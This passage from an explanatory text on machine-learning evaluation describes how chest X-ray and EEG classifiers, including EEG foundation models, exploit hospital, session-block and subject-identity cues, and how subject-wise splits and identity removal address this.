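To test the effect of the different disease rates directly, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each, while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
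|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score on the familiar hospitals rose whenever the disease was concentrated in one of them, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges for the scores there overlap.

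Testing within one hospital does not rule out the shortcut either. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

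Models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays showed the same pattern. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that the models were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on those from new ones. They suggest that the models may have relied on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

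### Pictures shown one class at a time

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The voltages drift as electrode contact and the person's state of mind change, so a short piece of the signal can be enough to tell roughly when in the session it was recorded.

The same fault affected an influential experiment by Spampinato and co-workers, in which six people looked at photographs from 40 classes, such as pandas and pizzas. Each person saw 50 pictures of one class in a row, for half a second each, with a ten-second break before the next class. The classifier had to name the class from the EEG signal, and every test picture came from the same 25-second block as many training pictures. The published accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Drift in the EEG voltage could reveal the block, and therefore the class, just as the timestamp did in the earlier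 example of mail recorded on Monday and video on Tuesday.

In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reran the released code on the released data and got 93.7%. The classifier was still 92.9% accurate when given only one millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. One instant cannot show how a brain's response to a picture develops, so the classifier must have used something that changed more slowly.

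When the researchers tested the classifier on a person it had not trained on, accuracy fell to 2.7%. That result alone is ambiguous because brain signals and electrode positions differ between people. They therefore made new recordings of one person viewing the same pictures, once in blocks by class and once in random order. They also tested the random-order recording with false labels, giving all pictures in a block the same arbitrary label even though the block contained many classes. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network, with and without a filter that removes slow changes in the signal.

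| Order of pictures | Labels | Linear, unfiltered | Network, unfiltered | Linear, filtered | Network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class blocks | True | 100% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random | True | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random | False, one per block | 100% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

As with application labels shuffled among whole flows, accuracy on the false labels measures only how well a classifier can recognise a block. Filtering stopped the linear classifier from recognising blocks but not the neural network, which must have used other time-related cues in the higher frequencies of the signal.

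Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, extended the recordings to six people. They trained classifiers on one session, with the classes shown in blocks, and tested them on another session from the same person. When both sessions showed the classes in the same order, accuracy on unfiltered data fell sharply but stayed above chance. For the one person who also saw the classes in a different order, it fell to chance. Testing on a separate session is therefore not enough if each class always appears at the same point. Recording network traffic on two days has the same problem if mail always comes first.

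The team that Li and colleagues had criticised disputed the size of the effect. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) argues that temporal correlations last seconds rather than minutes, and that showing pictures in rapid random order suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. False block labels inflated accuracy by less than 10% in the team's recordings, compared with about 50% in Li and colleagues' results.

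A later experiment addressed part of this objection by showing the pictures more slowly. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, showed one man 40,000 pictures in random order, each for two seconds with a one-second pause. Their best classifier reached 7.0% accuracy for 40 classes, and the type of network used in the original experiment reached 2.2%. The signal contained some information about the pictures, but this result gives little support to accuracies above 80%.

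Ahmed and colleagues could safely split trials randomly between training and test sets. Each 20-minute run contained ten pictures from every class, so recognising the run did not help a classifier identify the class. Researchers cannot safely use a random split for the packets of a flow, which all have the same application label, or for the readings of a patient, which all have the same diagnosis.

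### Pre-trained EEG models

Foundation models for EEG, which are pre-trained much like those for traffic, have the same problem. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) tested three of them, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*.

One task was to detect stress in 70 recordings from 17 people. For 14 of these people, every recording had the same label, so a model could usually get the label right by recognising the person. Wang et al. had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in 2025, with recordings from the same people in both training and test. Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that a model gets right, and guessing gives 0.5. When Lin, Wu and Jung put each person's recordings in either training or test, but not both, the three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

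The difference of more than 40 points exaggerates the effect of the split. The 0.90 came from the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 0.67. The two teams also trained their models differently. But even 0.67 is well above the scores for new people, which give no evidence that the models had learned to detect stress.

Many EEG benchmarks now keep each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, although Lin, Wu and Jung note that one still mixes people across the two for emotion recognition. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) still warns against shuffling individual trials and recommends splitting by session, block or person. It also says that researchers must choose electrodes and features using only the training data, because choosing them before the split lets information from the test set into the model.

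The models' outputs can be used to identify people even before fine-tuning on a labelled task. With the pre-trained weights frozen, a linear classifier identified the person from five seconds of signal with 59% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. ET-BERT, by contrast, could barely use shared session numbers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the EEG models increased the share of variation in their outputs due to differences between people, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

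Recognising a person still requires earlier recordings of that person. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) linked the outputs of frozen EEG models to individuals when it had reference recordings of the candidates, and does not claim to do so without them. A subject-wise split therefore stops a classifier from predicting a diagnosis by recognising someone from the training data, but the classifier can still use something that happens to be more common among the patients in a small dataset, such as a particular age range or electrode cap.

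### Identity without a field to delete

Researchers can delete a client port from every packet because they know which bytes contain it. A checksum may still preserve part of a deleted address, but the protocol's specification lists the fields used to calculate the checksum. X-rays, voice recordings and EEG signals have no such specification, and information about their source can be almost anywhere in the data.

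In the chest X-rays, a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue to the hospital. Covering it would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That number may be somewhat too high, because the network's value for each region also depends on the surrounding parts of the image. Still, the clues could include image compression, contrast and the scanner's processing, which affect the whole image.

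Lin, Wu and Jung removed one known source of identity from EEG signals, the broad background that remains when the peaks at particular frequencies are left out. Its shape differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. On recordings of 36 people at rest and doing mental arithmetic, removing it lowered LaBraM's accuracy at identifying the person from about 80% to 61%, compared with 3% for guessing. REVE's accuracy barely changed.

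They also tried erasing identity from the models' outputs instead of the signal. Their method changes the outputs as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can identify the person better than by guessing. On the arithmetic recordings, this improved the models' ability to tell arithmetic from rest by 6 to 12 points, so the differences between people had been making the task harder. But the guarantee doesn't cover more complex classifiers. On recordings made before and after a night without sleep, a small neural network could still identify the person from REVE's altered outputs 56% of the time.

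The arithmetic test was possible because each person supplied recordings of both classes. In another dataset from the same study, each of 65 people supplied one recording, and each person either had Alzheimer's disease or was healthy. Erasing everything that distinguishes one person from another would also erase whatever distinguishes the patients from the healthy group. No mask or change to the split can separate the effects of identity and disease within that dataset. Researchers would need more patients from other places, or independent evidence that the model is using a known effect of the disease.

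Testing a model on data from other hospitals can also fail to reveal a shortcut that is part of normal medical care. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Researchers would have to test the model on X-rays taken before treatment to expose the shortcut.
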